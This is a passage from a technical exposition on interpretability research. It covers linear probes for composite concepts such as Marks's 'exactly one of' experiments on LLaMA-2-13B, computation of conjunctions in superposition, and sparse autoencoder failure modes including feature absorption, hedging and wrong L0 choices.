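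Dan Friedman and colleagues (2025) come closer to such steps in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They worked with latents of sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They derived rules from the interactions between input and output features in the layer, rather than summarising the texts that activate a latent. A typical rule has the form "a Canadian city earlier in the text, followed by 'speaks', favours 'English'". Other rules state an absence, such as that the same pattern should not favour "English" if the city is Montreal. A few depend on counts, such as whether one word has occurred more often than another.

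In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, around a hundred rules of the first form described each of most latents well, whereas an interpretability researcher would usually name a latent in a phrase. More than a quarter of the latents also involved absence rules, even in the first layer. People who name a latent by reading the texts that activate it are likely to miss absence rules, because they don't read the texts in which Montreal switched it off.

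## What has a linear probe found when it detects a composite concept?

If a linear probe detects yellow shovels almost without error, the network may represent yellow shovels along their own direction, or it may represent only "yellow" and "shovel", which the probe then combines. One can distinguish these cases by looking at how the average activation changes when each part is present or absent.

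### Four averages

Take two parts, A and B, and sort the inputs into those with neither part, those with only A, those with only B and those with both. Call the mean activations of these groups $m_{00}$, $m_{10}$, $m_{01}$ and $m_{11}$, where the first digit stands for A and the second for B. On its own, A shifts the mean by $m_{10} - m_{00}$, and B shifts it by $m_{01} - m_{00}$. If these effects simply added up, $m_{11}$ would equal $m_{00}$ plus both shifts. The interaction term is the difference between the actual mean and this prediction:

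$$I = m_{11} - m_{10} - m_{01} + m_{00}$$

The same expression, written as $(m_{11} - m_{01}) - (m_{10} - m_{00})$, is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent.

Suppose *I* is zero. As long as the effects of A and B don't lie along the same line, some *w* makes each part raise a linear probe's score, *w* · *x*, by 1. Relative to the group with neither part, the groups with only A or only B score 1, and the group with both scores 2. A threshold of 1.5 therefore picks out "A and B", as it did for red squares. With a threshold of 0.5, the same direction detects "A or B", so the "and" comes only from the threshold, and we can't tell from the direction alone which composite concept the probe is for.

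A probe for "exactly one of A and B", by contrast, has to score the A-only and B-only groups above the threshold and the other two below. But if *I* is zero, then $m_{10} + m_{01} = m_{00} + m_{11}$, so the two groups that should pass have the same midpoint as the two that should fail. As with Olah's black circles and white triangles, no threshold can separate them.

If *I* is not zero, the sum of the scores that should be high exceeds the sum of the scores that should be low by −*w* · *I*, so the separation comes entirely from the interaction term. For every group's mean score to be on the correct side of the threshold by at least γ, the absolute value of *w* · *I* must be at least 4γ.

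This argument is about averages, but it also applies to individual inputs when the probe makes no errors, because if every member of a group scores above the threshold, the group's mean does too. So if a probe detects "exactly one" perfectly, the interaction term in that data can't be zero. The best possible accuracy is 75 percent if the interaction term is zero, the groups are equally common, and the activations lie close to their group means. A probe for "A or B" reaches this accuracy because it misclassifies only the inputs that contain both parts.

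An interaction term does not prove that the network has a feature for the composite. Suppose 80 percent of the yellow shovels in a dataset are plastic toys, compared with 20 percent of other yellow things, 10 percent of other shovels and 10 percent of everything else. If the network has a "toy" direction, that direction appears in the interaction term with a weight of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, even if the network never combines "yellow" with "shovel".

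### An example with noise

Suppose A adds 1 to coordinate *x*, B adds 1 to coordinate *y*, and coordinate *z* is 0.2 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. The interaction term is then (0, 0, 0.2).

| Input | Mean activation | *x* + *y* | *x* + *y* − 10*z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1, 0.2) | 2 | 0 |

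The score *x* + *y* with a threshold of 1.5 detects the conjunction without using *z*. The score *x* + *y* − 10*z* with a threshold of 0.5 detects "exactly one".

If each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in *x* + *y* has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The closest groups are then about 3.5 standard deviations from the threshold, and the probe misclassifies roughly one in 5,000 of their members. The noise in *x* + *y* − 10*z* is 0.1 × √102, or about 1.0, because the large weight on *z* also multiplies its noise. Each group is then only half a standard deviation from the threshold, and accuracy is about 69 percent, lower than the 75 percent a probe for "A or B" would get on the same task.

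Other weights don't help much. If *w* has length 1, the smallest margin can't exceed a quarter of the length of *I*. Here that limit is 0.05, or half the noise. To put every group three standard deviations from the threshold, *w* · *I* would have to be twelve times the noise along *w*. A reliable probe for "exactly one" is therefore evidence that the interaction is large relative to the noise along *w*.

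### Do language models represent "exactly one of"?

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks tested whether language models linearly represent "exactly one of A and B" for pairs of unrelated features. He expected that they would not, and was trying to refute Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had used such a representation to explain a puzzling experiment.

The experiment tested contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find, without labels, what a model represents as true. The method trains a probe to give opposite verdicts to two prompts that differ only in whether they answer a question with "true" or "false". The researchers at Google DeepMind added "banana" to both prompts in half of the pairs and "shed" to both in the rest. The trained probe distinguished the "banana" prompts from the "shed" prompts. Marks did not understand how it could, since both prompts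 in a pair contain the same added word but must get opposite verdicts.

Shah answered that the probe had learned "exactly one of: the prompt has 'banana', the prompt has 'false'". This gives opposite verdicts within every pair, and once the method combines the two verdicts, the result differs between banana pairs and shed pairs. But this explanation works only if the model's activations make "exactly one of" linearly readable. Shah suggested that a model might do this because directions for A, for B and for "exactly one" let a linear readout compute every true-or-false function of A and B, which could be useful in later layers.

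Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as that Bangkok is in Thailand, and 1,500 negated ones, such as that Oslo is not in Venezuela, from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. This gave him three features to combine: whether a statement begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not" and whether it is true. He trained probes on the layer 14 activations of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop, using 80 percent of the statements, and tested them on the others.

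The probes for "exactly one of" were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he checked. He cared most about "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'", because it is hard to see how this information would be useful to the model. Similar probes worked when he moved the name to the end of the statement, and when he appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed" to random text.

In another test, Marks subtracted the mean activation of the negated statements from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the other statements using their own mean. Probes could then no longer detect "not" by itself, but they could still detect "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'", because the subtraction does not change the interaction term *I*. Each mean depends only on B, so it enters the formula for *I* once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels.

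The probe had to be tested on new statements because a linear probe can usually fit any labels when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, and there were 2,400 training statements. But the test statements contained the same combinations of features as the training statements, so the results provide little evidence about how probes handle combinations they weren't trained on.

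The effect did not appear everywhere. One researcher paired "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for each part exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but the best probe for "exactly one" of the two reached only 75 percent, which is possible with a detector for "or". Another researcher found that probes in the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer. The effect is real for a few pairs of features in at least one model, but this evidence is far from enough to show that it holds for all pairs.

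### Why linear probes still generalise

Marks thought the effect would be shocking if it were general, because linear probes should then fail whenever the test data differs from the training data. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and another is *r* when exactly one of A and B is present and 0 otherwise. If a difference-of-means probe for A is trained on inputs that never contain B, exactly one is present whenever A is, so the probe gives the first coordinate a weight of 1 and the second a weight of *r*. Inputs with A score 1 + *r*², inputs without it score 0, and the threshold is halfway between.

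Suppose we now test the probe on inputs that all contain B. "Exactly one" is now true when A is absent, so inputs with A score 1 and inputs without A score *r*². If *r* is 1, the scores are equal and the probe does no better than chance. If *r* is 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.625. Without noise, the probe still classifies every input correctly, but the gap between the scores is smaller than in training.

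The argument therefore depends on "exactly one" having a direction as prominent as those of its parts, and in Marks's own data it apparently did not. He looked at the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. "Not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but "exactly one of the two" appeared only from about the sixth onwards. As one would then expect, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. Probes trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it, although this could also have other causes.

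A property that never varies in the training data can still tilt the direction a probe learns. Checking the training data for correlations won't catch this, because a constant property doesn't correlate with anything.

Marks also worried about the number of combinations. If models represented "exactly one of" for every pair of features, including pairs of combinations, *n* features would produce about 2<sup>*n*</sup> properties that a linear probe could read. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that linear probes can read every such combination, on all possible inputs, only if the activation has at least about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> dimensions. For 25 features, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than LLaMA-2-13B has. Models might therefore represent some pairs, but they can't represent all the longer combinations of even a few dozen freely varying features.

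### Useful computation or by-product?

Shah's explanation in terms of usefulness is convincing for some pairs. "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true if exactly one of two things holds: Oslo is in Venezuela, or the sentence contains "not". A model needs this combination to classify negated statements as true or false. The explanation is much less convincing for "Alice" and "not". The model may compute many combinations early on because the information that determines which it will need isn't available yet, but there's no direct evidence of this.

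Alternatively, the combinations a probe can read may be a by-product of other computation. Features A and B may share neurons or attention heads, so the model computes A slightly differently when B is present. Any systematic difference of this kind is by definition an interaction term. Or the model may have many useful features that each correlate slightly with "A and B", and a probe can detect the combination by adding them up. Marks gave this last explanation the most weight, although he found it surprising that such a sum would be accurate enough.

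He also tested whether passing the features through many layers would be enough without training. He shuffled LLaMA-2-13B's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes on the shuffled model could still read "Alice" and "not", but they reached no more than 75 percent accuracy for "exactly one", so something about training seems to matter. However, one reply reported that "exactly one of" could be read from random vectors passed through ten untrained layers, but only if each feature appeared many times in the input. Text may well contain this kind of redundancy, though perhaps not enough of it.

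For arbitrary pairs, a by-product seems the better explanation because it accounts for the faint directions without assuming they are useful to the model. It is also more plausible because neurons don't have to compute every combination separately.

### How a few neurons compute many conjunctions

One ReLU neuron can compute one conjunction, as in the "Michael Jordan" example. With 1,000 features, computing every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that a layer with far fewer neurons can make all of these conjunctions readable if only a few features are active at a time.

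Each neuron in their construction reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons whose subsets include both. Suppose there are three such neurons, which also read "dog", "car" and "sea" respectively:

| Picture | Dog neuron | Car neuron | Sea neuron | Average |
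|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow shovel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Yellow thing of another kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow shovel and a dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

If many more neurons read both "yellow" and "shovel", the dog would affect only a small fraction of them, and the errors would shrink. Each neuron helps represent many pairs, so it has no single meaning, and the conjunctions exist only as averages over groups of neurons.

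If the layer's inputs are not themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed for a fixed error ε grows only as a power of the logarithm of *m*, the number of features, and in proportion to 1/ε². If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √*m* according to the paper's theorem, though the abstract gives the larger *m*<sup>2/3</sup>. These results describe growth as *m* gets very large and don't determine how wide a layer should be in practice. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that for a million features the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion.

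Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise conjunctions readable. To read out "A and B", their proof adds a neuron's output if its weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. When only A is present, a neuron's output doesn't depend on its weight for B, so the added and subtracted outputs cancel on average. When both are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the two totals differ. The typical error falls as one over the square root of the number of neurons. The layer needs no training, and no later layer needs to use the result.

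A readout of the conjunction "A and B" also gives "exactly one" with little extra computation, because "exactly one" equals A + B − 2 × (A and B). For this to work, the readout must be close to 1 when both parts are present and close to 0 in all other cases. Hänni and colleagues distinguish this from the weaker condition that some threshold separates the cases, which is all a probe's accuracy measures. They show that features that meet only the weaker condition may be useless to the network, because there may be no next layer that could make their conjunction separable.

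The interaction term makes this distinction measurable. If the reading is always within ε of the correct 0 or 1, then *w* · *I* is at least 1 − 4ε. Without an interaction term, the error must therefore be at least 0.25 for some group. The score (*x* + *y*)/2 − 0.25 has exactly this error, with readings of −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. A test of whether the network has combined the parts should check whether a linear readout can keep the error below 0.25 for every group, not just whether a classifier gets the labels right.

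Hänni and colleagues suggest that their theorem about random layers could explain Marks's findings. The theorem shows that a readable combination can arise as a by-product, but it doesn't fit neatly with the shuffled LLaMA-2-13B, where the combination was not readable. It also assumes clean yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are active, and real activations may not meet those conditions. By-products of trained computation would fit both results.

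### What training produces

A network trained on such a task need not find the construction in the proof. Newgas (2025) tested this in *Compressed Computation* by training a layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise conjunctions of 100 inputs, of which three were active at a time. Every neuron ended up reading every input, with one of two weights, typically a small positive one such as 0.1 or a larger negative one such as −0.25. For any given pair, this sorts the neurons into four classes by the signs of their two weights. Newgas calculates their outputs with an offset of 0.05, ignoring interference from other inputs:

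| A, B | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the inner two and multiplying by 4 gives "A and B". Other combinations of the same columns give every other true-or-false function of A and B. For instance, adding the inner two columns, subtracting the last one twice and multiplying by 6⅔ gives "exactly one". Nobody trained the layer to compute "exactly one", but a linear probe could read it. This is a small example of the by-product account, although this layer was trained to compute every conjunction and a language model is not.

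When ten or more inputs were active at once, some of the networks no longer computed conjunctions. They estimated each one as about 0.4 times the sum of its two parts, with no interaction between the parts. If only inputs with both parts reach 0.8, a probe with a threshold of 0.6 would still classify the conjunction correctly.

Other toy experiments show how easy it is to mistake something else for computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute 100 nonlinear functions, because its error was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. Later researchers found that the task also contained a linear mixture of the inputs, and the network's advantage disappeared when they removed that mixture. Training on the fourth power of the error instead of the square did produce shared computation, with five to seven neurons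 for each function.

A network's size also limits how many composites it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any list of *q* conjunctions needs at least on the order of *q* log *q* parameters. For the networks they consider, this means at least about √(*q* log *q*) neurons, and they construct a network that comes close, with about √*q* log *q*. Merely storing *q* features could take as few as log *q* neurons.

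Their lower bound is compatible with the smaller numbers of Hänni and colleagues because the tasks differ. Shi and colleagues explain that computing one fixed collection of all pairs is easier than being able to compute any list in any order. For probing, this suggests that conjunctions nobody selected can be by-products that require few parameters, while a network that has to deliver particular conjunctions to its later layers must use parameters to specify them. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which kind of conjunction it has found.

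### Control tasks and description length

Researchers have used two older methods to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the network and how much from the probe. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, the tests with random word labels that Belinkov describes. Each word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were almost as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, and much more selective.

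High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe has memorised its answers, but the probe may still be computing the "and" itself. The probe for *x* + *y* > 1.5 memorises nothing, so it would pass a control with random word labels even though only the probe computes the "and". Selectivity doesn't rule out by-products either, because a conjunction can be read systematically from a random layer, whereas random labels for words cannot.

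One could instead give random labels to combinations of parts. This is a weak test with only two parts, because a linear probe can learn 14 of the 16 ways to label the four combinations without any interaction term, all except "exactly one" and its opposite. The coloured shapes are a better test. A linear probe can learn any labelling of the fifteen kinds of picture if each kind has its own direction, but it can't learn most labellings if the network just adds a colour vector to a shape vector. A high score on these random labels would therefore be evidence about how the network represents the pairs, and subtracting it from the score on the real labels would discard that evidence.

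Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed description-length probing in 2020, which asks how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender divides the labels into *S* blocks. The first block goes out without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. With *K* possible labels and *n*<sub>1</sub> examples in the first block, the total length is

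$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a confident mistake is expensive. The code is short if the probe learns the task from few examples. Voita and Titov found that random labels needed much longer codes than real ones, even where the accuracies were close.

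This would help with "exactly one of". If the interaction term lies along a faint direction, a probe may need many examples to find that direction, even if it eventually becomes very accurate, and its code would then be longer than the codes for the parts. Marks's accuracies alone don't show how easy the combinations were to learn.

Code length helps less with plain conjunctions. A short code for "yellow shovel" shows that the concept is easy to read, but the sum of prominent yellow and shovel features would be easy to read too. The baseline should also account for how often the concept appears. If one picture in 1,000 shows a yellow shovel, a code based only on that frequency needs about 11 bits on average to send 1,000 labels, so a probe shouldn't get credit just for using fewer than 1,000 bits.

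Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes with it. They place a successful probe near the bottom. Control tasks and code lengths can strengthen the evidence that a concept is present, but they can't show that the network uses it.

A probe for a composite concept that depends on meaning can also score well by detecting a combination of words. Marks gives the example of prompts that contain a film review and then describe its sentiment as positive or negative. The probe's target is whether the description is correct, which seems to depend on the meaning of both texts. Suppose that reviews containing "great" are mostly favourable. The description is then usually correct when the review contains "great" and the description says "positive", or when neither is true. If even a small model makes this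 combination readable as a by-product, a probe could score well without finding any representation of correctness. Testing the probe on favourable reviews that don't contain "great" would show whether it relies on this combination.

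## Why do sparse autoencoders merge some concepts and split others?

A linear probe is trained on labels, which tie it at least loosely to a concept. A sparse autoencoder has no labels and learns whatever latents reduce its loss. Both terms of that loss, the reconstruction error and the penalty on latent activity, can favour latents that match neither the network's features nor the concepts people have words for.

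### What merging saves

Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular unit vectors, and a blue square as their sum. A dictionary with one latent for each part reconstructs this activation by setting both latents to 1. A dictionary could instead have a merged latent whose direction is the unit vector halfway between the two. Setting that latent to √2 (about 1.41), the length of the sum, reconstructs the same activation.

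| Latents used for a blue square | Total activity (L1) | Active latents (L0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" at 1 and "square" at 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "blue square" at 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

This comparison assumes that all decoder directions have the same length. Without that rule, an SAE could halve every activity and double every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

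Many newer SAEs have no L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* most active latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *k* per input across a batch. Merging helps here too, because a blue square then uses one of the allowed active latents instead of two.

Merging still lowers the L1 penalty when the parts differ in strength. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, separate latents give a penalty of 1.5. A dictionary that also has the merged latent can set it to 0.71 and "blue" to 0.5, for a total of 1.21. Two latents are active either way, so merging has no advantage for a TopK SAE in this case.

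Adding a merged latent therefore lowers the loss whenever the dictionary has room for it. With eight latents, a dictionary of parts can reconstruct all fifteen coloured shapes, while a dictionary of merged latents can reconstruct only eight of them exactly. With fifteen latents, the dictionary can give each picture its own, and the loss then favours merged latents even if the network stores only parts.

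In larger dictionaries, a latent can be used either for a merged pair or for a feature that doesn't have a latent yet. If the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, a merged latent lowers the loss by about 0.059 each time its pair occurs. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because it removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1. So the merged latent lowers the average loss more if its pair is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Frequencies in text differ by much more than that, so a dictionary can have latents for common pairs while it still lacks many rare features.

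### Toy networks with known parts

It is hard to tell whether an SAE has merged a language model's true features, because nobody knows what they are. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) instead used a toy network with known features. The network compressed four features into two numbers and then reconstructed them. The features were in effect two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. After training, the network stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes likewise along the other, so each colour-shape pair lay along a diagonal.

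In the first dataset, the colour and the shape in an input always had the same strength. All five SAEs that the researchers trained on the network's activations learned mostly diagonals. Only one found any true part, and trying other learning rates and penalty weights didn't help. In the second dataset, the two strengths varied independently. To the researchers' surprise, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

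A commenter named Lawrence objected that the "true" features of the first dataset differed from those the researchers had intended. Because the strengths were always equal, every activation lay on a diagonal, so an SAE that learned the diagonals had described the data correctly. Learning the diagonals also reduced the sparsity penalty from twice the strength to √2 times the strength. Anders agreed that the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" in that case, and wished the post had gone straight to the second dataset.

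The second dataset's activations fill a square, and a uniformly filled square varies equally in every direction. Lawrence thought the dataset had a similar flaw because a square varies mainly along its diagonals. That isn't quite right, but latents along the diagonals do incur a slightly smaller penalty. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, latents for the parts have an average total activity of 1, while four diagonal latents reconstruct every point exactly with an average of 0.94. So the penalty does favour pairs over parts that vary independently in this dataset, although the margin is small.

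The researchers also tried a version in which 75 percent of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the true parts more often, but not reliably. The penalty can't easily explain why they still missed some. If the network still stores the features at right angles, the penalty now averages 0.63 for the parts and 0.77 for the diagonals. With four latents, the penalty is lower for the parts once more than about a fifth of the inputs contain only one part.

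Some of the merging may therefore come from training that gets stuck in a suboptimal solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post had prompted the experiment, commented that the SAEs often failed to minimize even their own training loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise reports a gap between the features that sparse coding could recover in principle and those that SAEs recover in practice.

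Till had proposed adding a penalty on latents whose directions are not at right angles to each other. The penalty didn't help in this network, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four true directions. Another commenter thought the rotation was fairly harmless, since averaging two diagonals recovers each colour. Anders doubted that this would work in a language model, where it is unclear how to recover a feature for "the" from latents for "the" in three different contexts.

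### How a general latent gets holes

Some concepts imply others. Every yellow shovel is a shovel, and the word "short" starts with S. Researchers call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. SAEs can distort such pairs in two ways.

In feature splitting, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This is mostly harmless, because the two together still cover "starts with L". It matters more if someone wants to know whether the network has a general "starts with L" feature, since the dictionary no longer has a latent for it.

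Feature absorption is more deceptive. A latent appears to detect the general concept but stays silent on certain examples, where a more specific latent takes over:

| Word | With a latent for each feature | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "starts with S" is active | "starts with S" is active |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" are active | Only "short" is active |

The reconstruction doesn't suffer, because the decoder direction of the "short" latent now includes the "starts with S" direction. To show how this lowers the loss, Chanin and colleagues gradually shift the parent into the child's latent. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the parent's direction and *f*<sub>2</sub> the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

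| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | *f*<sub>1</sub> − δ*f*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>1</sub> |
| Child | *f*<sub>2</sub> | *f*<sub>2</sub> + δ*f*<sub>1</sub> |

When both features are present, the parent latent has activity 1 − δ and the child latent has activity 1. The decoder then returns (1 − δ)*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + δ*f*<sub>1</sub>, which is exactly *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> for every δ. If $p_{11}$ is the probability of both features and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone, the average activity is

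$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the penalty pushes towards full absorption. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption lowers the penalty for "short" from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, the same reduction as for the blue square.

A latent for a conjunction can keep the latents for both of its parts from activating. If a dictionary has latents for "yellow", "shovel" and "yellow shovel", the sparsest code for a yellow shovel uses only the third. Someone who tests the "shovel" latent on yellow shovels would then find that it doesn't activate, although the network may represent both parts.

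In a toy dataset with four features, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), absorption appeared in their two latents but did not affect the others. Absorption was weaker when the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time. In that case, the parent's latent had an activity of 0.67 when both features were present and 1 when the parent was alone. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

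### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model using the first letter of a word, a general concept with undisputed labels. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, prompts containing lines like "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained linear probes on the activations at the new word and compared them with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The probes identified the first letter better than the best latents in any of the SAEs.

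In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 seemed to detect "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. The direction of latent 1085 overlaps only slightly with the probe's, about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

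The researchers then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed only the part of latent 1085 outside the probe's direction, the effect disappeared. So the model still used the general "starts with S" direction for "short", even though the general latent did not activate.

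Their absorption rate counts such cases in four steps:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter, adding further latents as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the probe is right.
3. Remove the other latents on each of these words. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect overlaps with the probe's direction and has an effect at least 1.0 greater than the runner-up.
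4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

The rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or where the general latent is still weakly active. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of this model, because later layers have already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Even so, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. A later paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 40 active latents, so about half of the words the probe got right were missing from the latents for their first letter.

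A strong penalty can also remove the specific latents instead. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as "fruit", with *k* of its members active at once and each member differing from the family's shared direction by a vector of length α. Using only the shared direction becomes cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

This follows from comparing the losses. The shared latent adds λ to the loss plus a squared error of α² for each member, while separate latents add λ for each member and leave no error. With three active members and α = 0.3, the shared latent has the lower loss when λ is above 0.135. *HiPACE* also calls this absorption, although here the details specific to apples and pears are lost, whereas in the first-letter task the general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should.

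### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but narrow ones have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that when a narrow SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated features, that latent also picks up some of the other feature. They call this hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

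Suppose 30 percent of inputs contain only a parent feature, 10 percent contain the parent and its child, and the dictionary has one latent. If the latent points along the parent's direction, it reconstructs the parent-only inputs perfectly but misses the child in the others, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent towards the child adds a small error to the parent-only inputs and reduces the large error on inputs with both features. Because the loss squares the errors, this lowers the average. The best direction is the parent's plus about 0.3 times the child's, which gives an average squared error of 0.07.

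Hedging can occur without a strict hierarchy. A latent also picks up a negative amount of any feature that tends to be absent when its own feature is present. In the toy experiments, a stronger L1 penalty could prevent hedging between weakly correlated features, but not between a parent and its child or between features that tend to exclude each other.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They measured this shift and subtracted the shift expected along random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but every SAE showed some, even at 65,536 latents.

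In one experiment, researchers added a single latent to a sparse autoencoder, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed the most responded to "rel", an attribute used for these and other kinds of links. Before the change, the "rel" latent had contained some of the more specific style sheet feature. Similarly, a "shovel" latent could contain some "yellow" if many shovels in the training data are yellow.

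### The wrong number of active latents

L0, the average number of active latents per input, matters as well as the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that some values of L0 are wrong, though researchers have usually chosen it freely, trading sparser descriptions against better reconstruction.

They built toy activations from five features, each present 40 percent of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialised another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the correlated feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents mixed in a negative amount of it.

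In a larger version with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had errors in every latent, but one with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features at the same L0. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

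A latent that tracks one rare feature should have a decoder direction that barely overlaps with most activations, but a latent that mixes many features will overlap with many activations unrelated to its supposed concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this overlap as a test that needs no labels, and in the toy data it was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

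The evidence for an L0 of 200 is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many features these models use for a token. A single L0 may also not suit every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed a remedy for absorption that changes the reconstruction error. Their Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own:

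$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

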